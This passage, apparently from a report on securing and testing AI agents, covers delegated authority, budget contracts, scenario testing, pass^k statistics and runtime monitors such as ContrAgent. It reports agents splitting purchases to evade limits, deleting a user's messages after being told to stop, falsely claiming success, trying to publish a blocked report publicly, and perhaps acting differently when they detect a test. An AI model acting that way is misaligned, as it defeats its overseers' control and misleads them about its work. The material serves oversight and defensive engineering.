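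Companies can do much of this with existing standards, many of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Work aimed more directly at agents is less advanced.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access on a user's behalf | Standard, widely deployed |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program an identity that others can verify | Standard, in use |
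| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both | Standard, available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a specific transaction, such as one payment | Standard, available |
| WIMSE | Carries a program's identity across several systems | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass authorisation details along a chain of calls | In development |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (AIMS) | Treats an agent as a program with delegated authority and keeps the user's context for audit | Draft |
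| FIDO agent credentials | Tie a consumer's agent to the consumer | Early work |

NIST (2026) finalised general guidance on protecting access tokens in September, but its work on agents is less advanced. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

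For purchases, a signed payment mandate can record more of the buyer's intention than a scope. Google published a specification for these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A buyer who is present signs for the exact items and price, while a buyer who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy once an offer meets them. The seller and the bank can check the signature. But if a mandate limits the price of each order and not the number of orders, the agent could still split a purchase to get around the limit.

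Existing standards are weaker at narrowing authority. An extension to OAuth called token exchange can record a chain of who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* points out that nothing in it computes a smaller scope at each step. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, do make narrowing possible. The issuer has a secret key K and signs the token's identifier with HMAC, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

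s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

An agent that wants to pass on a narrower token adds a restriction c, such as "furniture only", and computes a new signature from the old one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c)

The token's holder hands over the identifier, c and s₁, but keeps s₀. The issuer can recompute the whole chain from K, but the recipient can't remove c without s₀. The CAPMAS system applies such tokens to agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of scope may still depend on a model. If the model picks too broad a scope, the cryptography only prevents anyone from widening it further.

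Withdrawing authority is harder when several agents share a helper. If the purchasing agent and a facilities agent use the same price checker, the company may want to cut off the purchasing agent without disabling the checker. VERA, another system in that survey, treats delegations as links in a graph. After someone revokes a link, a shared agent stays available if another independent and valid path leads to it. Short-lived credentials also help, because a forgotten one soon expires.

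*Agentic AI Service Architecture Based on SOA*, by Choi, Kang and Park, builds these checks into the registry that service computing used for finding services. The registry requires an agent to provide signed proof of the ability it claims, verifies the signature, checks that the issuer has not revoked the proof, and only then issues a short-lived token. Choi, Kang and Park demonstrated the process with an image-classification task on a local network and acknowledge that larger deployments need further security work.

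### Budgets and their conservation

Rights limit which actions an agent may take, but not how often. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. The agents presumably had permission to make each call.

Ye and Tan's remedy is a contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

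- I specifies the inputs the agent accepts.
- O specifies the output and its minimum quality.
- S lists the tools and abilities the agent may use.
- R sets a budget for each resource, such as money, web searches or tokens. (These tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with access tokens.)
- T sets the start time and the duration.
- Φ contains the success criteria, each with a weight.
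- Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of success, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation.

A contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. It counts as fulfilled once the total weight of the criteria met in Φ reaches a threshold θ, so an agent can fail one criterion and still succeed. A rule that must always hold therefore doesn't belong in Φ.

When several agents share a budget B, their total consumption must not exceed it. If c_j is what agent j has used, Ye and Tan's conservation law requires, for every resource:

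Σ c_j ≤ B

The agent that delegates gives each sub-agent an allocation b_j, and the allocations must not add up to more than B. It can divide the budget equally, by expected difficulty, or according to what the sub-agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent. When an agent finishes, whatever it hasn't used returns to a common pool:

B_available = B_reserve + Σ (b_j − c_j), summed over the agents that have finished

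Consumption can exceed the budget even when the allocations add up correctly. The harness receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so if one long call goes over, the harness can only prevent the next one.

### Four experiments

Ye and Tan tested the framework with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem twice. Under a contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and regular updates on what remained. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

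Average token use fell by 90 per cent under contract, from 34,606 to 3,461, and its variance fell by a factor of 525. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, or five fewer of the 70 problems. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Token use per solved problem still fell to about a ninth of its previous level. The 50,000-token limit can rarely have stopped a run, because average use was far below it. Most of the reduction probably came from the lower cap on rounds and the updates about the remaining budget, whose effects the experiment did not separate.

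Another experiment tested the conservation law by having three agents research, analyse and report on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan found no violations, which is unsurprising because the software checks the sum of the allocations before the agents start. One agent with an allocation of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts than without, but only 1.4 times lower when one very poor run without a contract is excluded.

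Ye and Tan also gave agents 50 logic puzzles under three settings. Agents solved 70 per cent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76 per cent with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86 per cent with more reasoning and 90 seconds. Ye and Tan see this as a trade-off between resources and quality. However, 26 per cent of runs timed out in the fastest setting and 10 per cent in the slowest. If timeouts counted as failures, this 16-point drop could account for the whole difference in success between those two settings, so the deadline may have mattered more than the reasoning.

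The smallest experiment used 24 scenarios in which an agent had to write an urgent message during a crisis. Agents whose contract set a quality threshold and a cap on rounds used 23 per cent fewer tokens than agents without a contract, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

The experiments give good reason to cap rounds and stop runaway agents, a useful but fairly modest result. They do not test whether agents stay within the authority a person meant to give them.

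### Dividing 20,000 euros

A budget for purchases is easier to enforce than one for tokens, because the harness can know the price before the agent places the order. In the constructed office job, a manager has approved 20,000 euros for the whole need. The purchasing agent uses three sub-agents, whose expected costs are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The harness holds back 10 per cent, or 2,000 euros, and divides the remaining 18,000:

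- Laptops: 5/9 × 18,000 = 10,000 euros
- Furniture: 3/9 × 18,000 = 6,000 euros
- Network hardware: 1/9 × 18,000 = 2,000 euros

A fourth sub-agent now requests 3,000 euros for software licences. The harness has already allocated 18,000 euros to the other three, so approving the request would bring total allocations to 21,000 euros, which exceeds the budget. The harness must refuse, even though the three have spent only 9,000 euros so far. If it counted spending instead of allocations, it would approve the request, and the four sub-agents could then spend 21,000 euros in total without any of them exceeding its own allocation.

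The furniture agent later finishes, having spent 4,700 euros, and returns 1,300. The pool now holds 2,000 + 1,300 = 3,300 euros, which covers the licences but leaves only 300 for unexpected costs. Ye and Tan's formula makes the reserve available to any new request, so a company that wants to keep it for delivery charges and price changes needs a separate rule. The harness must also check the pool and record the new allocation in a single step. Otherwise, it could allocate the same money to two requests that arrive together.

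The delegation contract covers laptops, furniture and network hardware, but not software licences. To buy licences, the purchasing agent has to ask the manager to extend the contract, however much money is left in the pool.

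## Testing the service before release

The example purchasing agent now has a behaviour contract, a delegation contract and a budget. Before releasing it, the company needs evidence that the agent will keep to them. One successful test run shows that the agent can behave correctly, but not how often it will. Suppose the company tests it by requesting laptops costing 18,000 euros, which the agent should refer to a manager. An agent that bypasses the manager in one run out of ten would still have a 90% chance of passing this test.

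The result is also hard to grade because the contract allows more than one outcome, so testers can't compare the agent's order with a single expected order. They have to judge each result against the contract and repeat the test enough times to estimate how often the agent passes.

### Building a scenario library

Song starts with a library of scenarios, each describing a situation, the rules it tests and the outcome the contract requires. They fall into four categories, shown here with constructed purchasing examples:

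| Category | Situation | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | An employee needs a monitor, and three approved suppliers have it | An order with any of the three, after comparing offers |
| Boundary | Laptops cost 4,900 euros and delivery adds 150 | A request for approval, or a cheaper offer within the limit |
| Failure | The ledger times out during a check of earlier purchases | No order, and a report that the total is unknown |
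| Adversarial | A supplier's offer includes a sentence claiming that a manager has approved 18,000 euros | A request for approval from the actual manager |

A scenario can also specify how a simulated user behaves. In one of Song's examples, an agent that moderates product reviews cannot reach its policy service. The simulated customer presses the agent for its best guess, and the agent passes only if it declines and sends the review to a person.

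Programs can generate dozens of variations from each scenario before anyone has collected real cases. Experts then build a more reliable set from real cases and decide the correct outcome for each. Song reserves part of this set for the final check so developers can't tune the agent to it. If someone opens a reserved case to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary tests and a new one replaces it. Cases from past failures stay in the library, so the 18,000-euro laptop request would become a permanent test.

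### Replaying tool calls

Testing against live suppliers would be slow, and some tests would result in real laptop purchases, so testers replace the tools with simulated ones that return recorded responses.

The simplest method returns the recorded tool responses in their original order. If the agent checked the ledger and then the prices in the recorded run, a new version that checks the prices first would receive the ledger's response to its price request and fail, although either order is fine. Song's simulated tools instead match each call by its arguments and the current state of the session, so a request for the laptop budget returns the budget whenever the agent makes it.

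The recordings need to keep the gaps and errors in the real data, because a ledger that always responds can't test how the agent handles a timeout. Simulated tools must also keep track of changes. If the simulated ledger still showed no earlier purchases after each of the four laptop orders, a check on the running total could not detect that the purchase had been split.

### Four tiers of tests

Running every scenario against a language model after every edit would cost too much, so Song divides the work into four tiers:

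1. The first tier tests the ordinary code around the model, using prewritten model responses. For the purchasing agent, it would check that the harness adds up orders correctly and blocks one that lacks approval. It also confirms that every rule in the contract has at least one scenario and one automated check.
2. The second runs the real model on 5 to 15 per cent of the cases whenever a developer proposes a change. This selection always includes every safety scenario and every previously fixed failure. Testers don't substitute a cheaper model, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.
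3. The third runs the whole library, with generated variations, long conversations and deliberate attacks.
4. The fourth compares the new version with the current one on the reserved cases.

Song has not tested whether this arrangement finds more faults than a simpler one. Song suggests that a team start with one contract, 8 to 20 scenarios, tests of the surrounding code and one repeatable replay.

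### Repeated runs and pass^k

A release threshold has to account for variation between runs, so Song's contracts set their targets in pass^k. This measure comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It counts a test case as passed only if all k runs succeed. Pass@k requires only one success, so it measures what an agent can do rather than what it does reliably.

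If an agent passes a case with probability p and its runs are independent, it passes all k runs with probability p^k. For p = 0.95 and k = 8, that is 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. The average alone does not determine pass^k, because it also depends on how the failures are spread over the cases:

| Spread of failures | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 95% of the time | 95% | 66% |
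| Half the cases always pass, half pass 90% of the time | 95% | 72% |
| 19 cases in 20 always pass, one always fails | 95% | 95% |

The second figure is the average of 1 and 0.9^8. In the third row, testers can find the failing case and a developer can work on it, whereas in the first row any case may fail on any day.

Real agents fall in between. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each of tau-bench's shopping tasks. It succeeded in 79 per cent of runs, with a pass@4 of 92 per cent and a pass^4 of 58 per cent. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^4 would have been 39 per cent.

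*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a newer experiment, also found that failures were clustered. It tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, with three runs of each case. When a model acted without a required permission in any run of a case, it did so in at least two of the three runs 68 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each passed 52.5 per cent of all runs, but Opus passed all three runs in 13 cases and Grok in 18. With so few cases, that difference may be due to chance.

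Song sets thresholds for each scenario separately, using three to five runs per case. The target is 100 per cent for rules on safety, authority and abstention, and might be 95 per cent for a typical quality rule. Song uses a constructed example to show why an overall score is not enough. An edit to the review agent's instructions raises its overall score from 91 to 93.5 per cent, because it refers fewer harmless reviews to people. But the edited agent also publishes personal data in 3 of 20 test cases, so it fails the threshold for that rule and cannot be released.

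### How many clean runs are enough

A perfect score over five runs is still weak evidence about a rare violation. If an agent breaks a rule at rate r and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − r)^n. To rule out a rate of r or more with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

Testers need 299 runs without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 per cent. Five clean runs rule out only rates above 45 per cent, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. If testers see one violation, they need 473 runs in total to support the same 1 per cent bound.

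Repeating the same few cases is not enough to show that violations are rare. Suppose testers run 20 safety cases five times each and see no violation. If all 100 runs are independent, the violation rate is probably below 3 per cent. If every repetition of a case gives the same result, the 100 runs provide only as much information as 20, and the upper bound rises to 14 per cent. Failures in BABA-Bench often recur when a case is repeated, so testers who can do a few hundred runs should spend most of them on different cases. Even then, the bound applies only to requests like the ones they tested.

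### Stopping a test early

Test runs cost money, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to use fewer of them. Testers choose a required success rate and calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval around the rate they observe. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. With a requirement of 85 per cent, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval starts at about 79 per cent. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval starts at about 83 per cent, so the verdict is still inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, it starts just above 85 per cent, and the agent passes.

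AgentAssay can also decide after each run whether to continue, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose testers want to distinguish a success rate of at least 90 per cent from one of at most 80. They accept a 5 per cent risk of failing a good agent and a 10 per cent risk of passing a bad one. They keep a running score that starts at zero:

- A successful run adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12.
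- A failed run adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69.
- The test ends with a pass at ln(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25, and with a fail at ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.89.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass an agent, and five failures in a row are enough to fail it. Mixed results take longer to decide. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 90 per cent needs a little over 50 runs on average, about half as many as a fixed-size test would need.

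Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 22 runs instead of 100. However, every agent in that experiment succeeded in every run, and the method reaches a pass fastest when that happens. No agent's success rate had fallen, so the experiment does not show how often the method would catch one that had. The tasks were also small, costing about 29 cents for 100 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Even halving the number of runs would save at least $12,500.

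Early stopping suits quality rules with thresholds such as 90 per cent. It helps much less with hard rules, because 22 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of almost 13 per cent.

### Checking the result and the path

All these calculations depend on what counts as a success. tau-bench mainly compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Suppose the agent in the constructed case orders the laptops and gets the manager's approval an hour later. The final records contain a valid order and a valid approval, just as they would if the manager had approved first. Only the trace shows that the company committed 18,000 euros without a review.

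Cao and colleagues reexamined tau-bench runs that had counted as successes and found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model. Excluding those runs lowered GPT-5's pass^4 on shopping tasks from 58 to 24 per cent. Their broad definition of a violation covers forbidden actions, wrong statements about policy and questions the agent left unanswered. Forbidden actions made up only about a third of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks.

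*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* tests ContrAgent, a system that checks recorded tool calls against written rules. On tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, Claude 3.7 had a pass^4 of 25 to 60 per cent for outcomes, depending on the domain. When runs also had to follow every rule, pass^4 fell to zero in all three domains. Most of that drop came from one formatting rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs. Without it, pass^4 was 59, 26 and 19 per cent, fairly close to the figures for outcomes alone. A contract's owner would probably make this a soft rule, and the score of zero is weak evidence about whether the agent was safe to use.

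Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, but the problem persists in models from 2026. In BABA-Bench, a program checks each action as the agent takes it, for example by testing whether the patient has agreed to share medical records. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28 per cent) broke a procedural rule. The share was 11 per cent in easy cases and 45 per cent in hard ones. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6 per cent of runs, and a company that chose by outcomes alone would have preferred it by a wide margin. But 36 per cent of its successful runs broke a rule, compared with 14 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

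Vasudevan and colleagues found that successful runs with a violation were longer than those without (80 steps versus 56), so these agents were not taking shortcuts. In one case, the patient allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's details and cited the earlier consent, which did not cover the clinic.

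Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, tested agents on work closer to purchasing, in 65 simulated office jobs, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one job, any disputed item above 5,000 dollars needed a manager's approval. The approval for a 7,500-dollar item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's account and had retrieved every fact it needed to refuse, but it then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the item.

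The best model in that benchmark, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2 per cent of runs. The best score a month earlier was 21.9 per cent, so these figures may soon be out of date. The grading is strict, with an average of 13 requirements per job. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed requirement, the leading models' scores from the earlier round roughly doubled.

Instructions that keep an agent working can make it more likely to break rules. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness included an instruction to complete the task and prompted agents again whenever they stopped early. This increased violations among the 12 open models tested, and almost all violations came after the agent had read the rule. The agents also broke rules they found in their working environment more often than the same rules stated by the user. Testers should therefore use the same completion instructions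 as in live operation and leave the rules in the working environment for the agent to find.

Violations were less common on other benchmarks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that 95 to 99 per cent of the successful airline runs it examined on tau2-bench were free of violations. A forbidden change to a booking usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run counts as a failure. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of the runs that had any, but met the full contract in only 66.8 per cent. In most of the failures, the agent left work incomplete.

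The results differ largely because the benchmarks check different things. Testers can learn a good deal from the final state if they examine all of it. One job in HANDBOOK.md is to schedule three interviews in a calendar that already contains 283 events, and the agent passes only if the calendar ends with exactly 286. But testers can't tell from the final state whether permission came before or after an action unless the records include the time of each. For the purchasing agent, testers should check the path for approvals, evidence and forbidden actions, and otherwise let the agent work in any order.

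Path checks can also show that part of a job does not need an agent. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps, the share of runs that reached every outcome without a violation rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for one model and from 44 to 97.2 per cent for the other. A common purchase with a known safe route is therefore a good candidate for a workflow instead of an agent.

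### Errors in grading

Code can check whether an approval came before an order, but it cannot easily check whether the agent described a warranty accurately. Testers often use another language model to make such judgements, but it also makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as a grader, checked by hand 150 of the errors it reported, and confirmed 89 per cent. In a separate review of 131 successful airline runs that it had marked as violations, they confirmed 94 to 95 per cent. Both checks covered only problems the grader had reported, so neither shows how many it missed.

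When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can flag more clean runs than runs with violations. Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 contain a violation, and a grader catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean runs. It will flag about 59 runs, only nine of which contain a violation. People can review those 59, but they won't see the one it missed. Missed violations also weaken the upper bound on the violation rate that clean runs support. If a grader misses three violations in ten, 299 runs that it marks as clean support a bound of about 1.4 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

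For these reasons, Song uses code rather than a model to check safety and authority. BABA-Bench uses no model as a grader at all, so it leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require judgement.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for either kind of check. In BABA-Bench, 32 per cent of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the work was complete came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Panavas and colleagues found that at the end of nearly every failed run, the agent confidently stated that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Model graders may not catch such claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that they systematically failed to detect false reports of success on tau2-bench, and that a small, specially trained classifier worked better.

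Human graders also disagree with each other. Two reviewers who independently classified the summaries in BABA-Bench reached a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What simulation misses

A recording contains only what happened in the original run. If the agent contacts a supplier that nobody recorded, someone has to invent the response, and the test then depends on how realistic the invented response is. Song warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots. For example, a model that plays an unusually patient supplier may also fail to penalize an agent that keeps changing its order when the same model grades the test.

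Simulated people also cause mechanical errors. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to act. Some of these runs still counted as successes.

An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Simulated companies tend to have tidy records, invented names and suppliers that answer at once. If the model infers from these clues that no real money is at stake, it may behave differently from how it would in live use. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because each run contains the same clues. Testers can make the simulation more realistic by using messy records from real purchases, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

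Song therefore requires a trial on a small share of real work before full release. In the constructed case, the company could begin at level L1, where the agent drafts each order and an employee submits it. The employee can reject a bad order before it costs anything, and the company can compare the drafts with the agent's results in simulation. However, at 20 purchases a month, the company would need 15 months to observe 300 of them.

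## Checking and undoing actions while the service runs

However long the trial lasts, it covers only a few of the plans an agent could form. An agent that takes ten steps and can call any of ten tools at each step has ten billion possible sequences of tool calls, and more if the suppliers, products and quantities vary. Testers can estimate how often the agent breaks a rule on requests like the ones they tried, but the company also needs a way to stop breaches that nobody foresaw.

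A runtime monitor is a program in the harness that checks each proposed tool call against the rules before the call reaches the tool. It judges only the next call, so it doesn't need to predict the agent's plan, but it has to run outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A monitor would have held each deletion until she approved it. Kaul and colleagues treat the agent's own software as untrusted for this reason, and route every consequential action through a separate checkpoint. The checkpoint works only if the agent can't bypass it, for example by using a saved password for the ordering system.

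### From a written rule to a verdict

ContrAgent can apply the same rules to recorded runs and to an agent as it works. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives the example of a refund policy that requires the agent to get approval before any refund and allows it to refund at most 42 dollars.

The person writing the rules starts with predicates, which are true-or-false tests of a tool call or of the session so far:

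- Call(refund) is true if the agent is calling the refund tool.
- Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 is true if the proposed refund is at most 42 dollars.
- Cnt(refund) ≤ 2 is true if the session contains no more than two refunds.
- OutHas(approval, "granted") is true if the approval tool's reply contains the word "granted".

Ordinary code evaluates these tests, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same answer.

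A contract combines predicates into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent stays within the authorised limit. The monitor can then report a failure of the policy service separately from any breach by the agent.

Many rules concern the order of events, so ContrAgent writes both parts in linear temporal logic over finite traces. This adds four operators to ordinary logic: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next action) and U (until). The rule on approval becomes:

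(¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund

In words, the agent makes no refund until it has approval, and none at all if approval never comes. "Approved" should test the approval tool's reply, because an agent that asked for approval may have been refused.

Software then translates the formula into a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed moves between them. This one has three states. It starts in "no approval yet" and moves to "approved" when the approval arrives. If a refund comes first, it moves to "violated" and stays there. Counters and amounts stay outside the automaton, which keeps it small. ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton.

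The verdict is "fail" if the guarantee can no longer hold, "idle" if the assumption can no longer hold, and "active" otherwise. Suppose the agent has approval and proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The amount test is false, so the call would make the contract fail. The monitor rejects the call before any money moves and removes it from its record so the agent can continue the session.

### Rules that only the end of a run can settle

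The rule "never refund before approval" can be enforced immediately because a single identifiable call breaks it, and nothing the agent does later can change that. Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property.

"Always confirm afterwards", written G(refund → F confirm), works differently because the agent might still send the confirmation at any point in the session. The contract therefore stays active until the agent tries to finish, when ContrAgent reminds it of the outstanding confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send one, the verdict becomes "fail", but the refund has already gone out.

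A stricter version, G(refund → X confirm), requires the confirmation to be the next action. The monitor can now reject anything else the agent proposes, but it still can't make the agent send it. If a follow-up is important, the harness should send it itself.

### Which laptop order the monitor blocks

In the constructed purchasing case, a monitor can apply a limit to the running total for each need. Let T(n) be the total committed to need n, including the proposed order, and A(n) the amount a manager has approved for it, or zero if there is no approval. The rule is:

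G(order → (T(n) ≤ 5,000 ∨ T(n) ≤ A(n)))

The four orders of 4,500 euros then give these results:

| Proposed order | T(n) if it goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,500 euros | Allowed |
| Second | 9,000 euros | Blocked |
| Third | 9,000 euros | Blocked |
| Fourth | 9,000 euros | Blocked |

The total stays at 4,500 euros after each rejection because the blocked order never went through. Rule R07, which also counts the expected cost of the whole need, would block the first order as well. The harness should take the expected cost from a price list or the original request, because an agent that supplied its own estimate could pass the check by giving a low one.

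ContrAgent's published predicates count calls and read amounts but do not include a total for each need, so the company would have to add one. The counters also cover only a single session, so the harness would have to load earlier orders from the ledger. Some commercial products keep no history. According to Marín and Chaudhary, the policy engine in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore evaluates each action without a record of previous ones. Such an engine would allow all four orders unless another program supplied the running total.

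### The SOPBench test

ContrAgent's developers tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent follows standard operating procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

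| Set-up | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting and the second model both made the agent safer, largely by stopping it from doing things it was allowed to do. This problem grew with the number of rules. The prompted agent completed 87 per cent of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18 per cent with ten or more. ContrAgent's completion rate never fell below 77 per cent. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second model.

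With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94 to 45 per cent. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 per cent because its verdicts don't depend on how well the agent understands the rules. Its success rate fell from 90 to 68 per cent, since a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

The 98 per cent may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured constraints, which are much easier to formalise than a company's purchasing manual. The developers also replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedures, and ContrAgent caught only about 75 per cent of them, including 55 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the rules, because correcting the most influential predicate raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Two of the three developers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent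 grew out of the company's software, so an independent test would be welcome.

### Event rules and verified code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier system with a simpler rule format, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a proposed bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. Rules can also be triggered when the agent finishes, so a company could use one to send a confirmation that the agent forgot.

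AgentSpec's rules stopped all the hazardous tasks in a test with simulated household robots, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. But Wang and colleagues had written those rules from descriptions of the hazards in the benchmark. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 71 per cent of the hazards. Programmers can write AgentSpec checks that depend on earlier events in the run, but they have to code each one themselves. ContrAgent's temporal formulas express such conditions directly, and software can search a set of them for conflicting rules.

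*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the checking program. The user describes a policy in ordinary words, and the model produces code and formal conditions that the code must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs tests. A program verifier then tries to prove that the code's result meets the required conditions whenever the conditions for running the code hold. If the proof fails, the model revises the code and the verifier tries again.

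The proof shows that the code matches the formal conditions, but the model wrote those conditions too, and they may not match what the user meant. At run time, another model call extracts the facts that the code checks, such as an email's recipients. If it leaves out a recipient, the verified code can approve an email that should be blocked. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and ask users to check the conditions by hand.

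### What a monitor misses

ContrAgent checks only the structure of a tool call. The purchasing agent could order the wrong laptops from an approved supplier at a permitted price, and every predicate would hold. It could also email a supplier to say that the company will take 40 machines. The monitor would allow the email, although the supplier might reasonably regard it as a commitment.

The same pattern appeared when ContrAgent's developers replayed runs in which outsiders had planted instructions in material the agents read. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

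A monitor also enforces a bad rule, such as the original limit on each order, as reliably as a good one. It can't use information it never receives, such as a manager's refusal by telephone or an order that a colleague placed by hand. ContrAgent depends on the surrounding software to report events accurately. If that software loses the record of an order, the running total will be too low.

### What follows a block

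When the monitor rejects a call, the harness can refuse it outright, suggest a safe alternative or ask a person. ContrAgent lets each contract specify one of these responses and sends the agent a short explanation, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund.

Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

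| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call, without explanation | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Agents completed far more tasks when told which rule they had broken. But if the offending action wasn't also blocked, they sometimes went ahead with it anyway.

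An agent that cannot complete an action may try a worse one instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. The harness must therefore check every alternative like any other call, and should eventually stop the agent from trying more alternatives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

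A person's refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. If a manager rejects the second laptop order only as a single action, the agent may try the same purchase with another supplier.

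### How well people review requests

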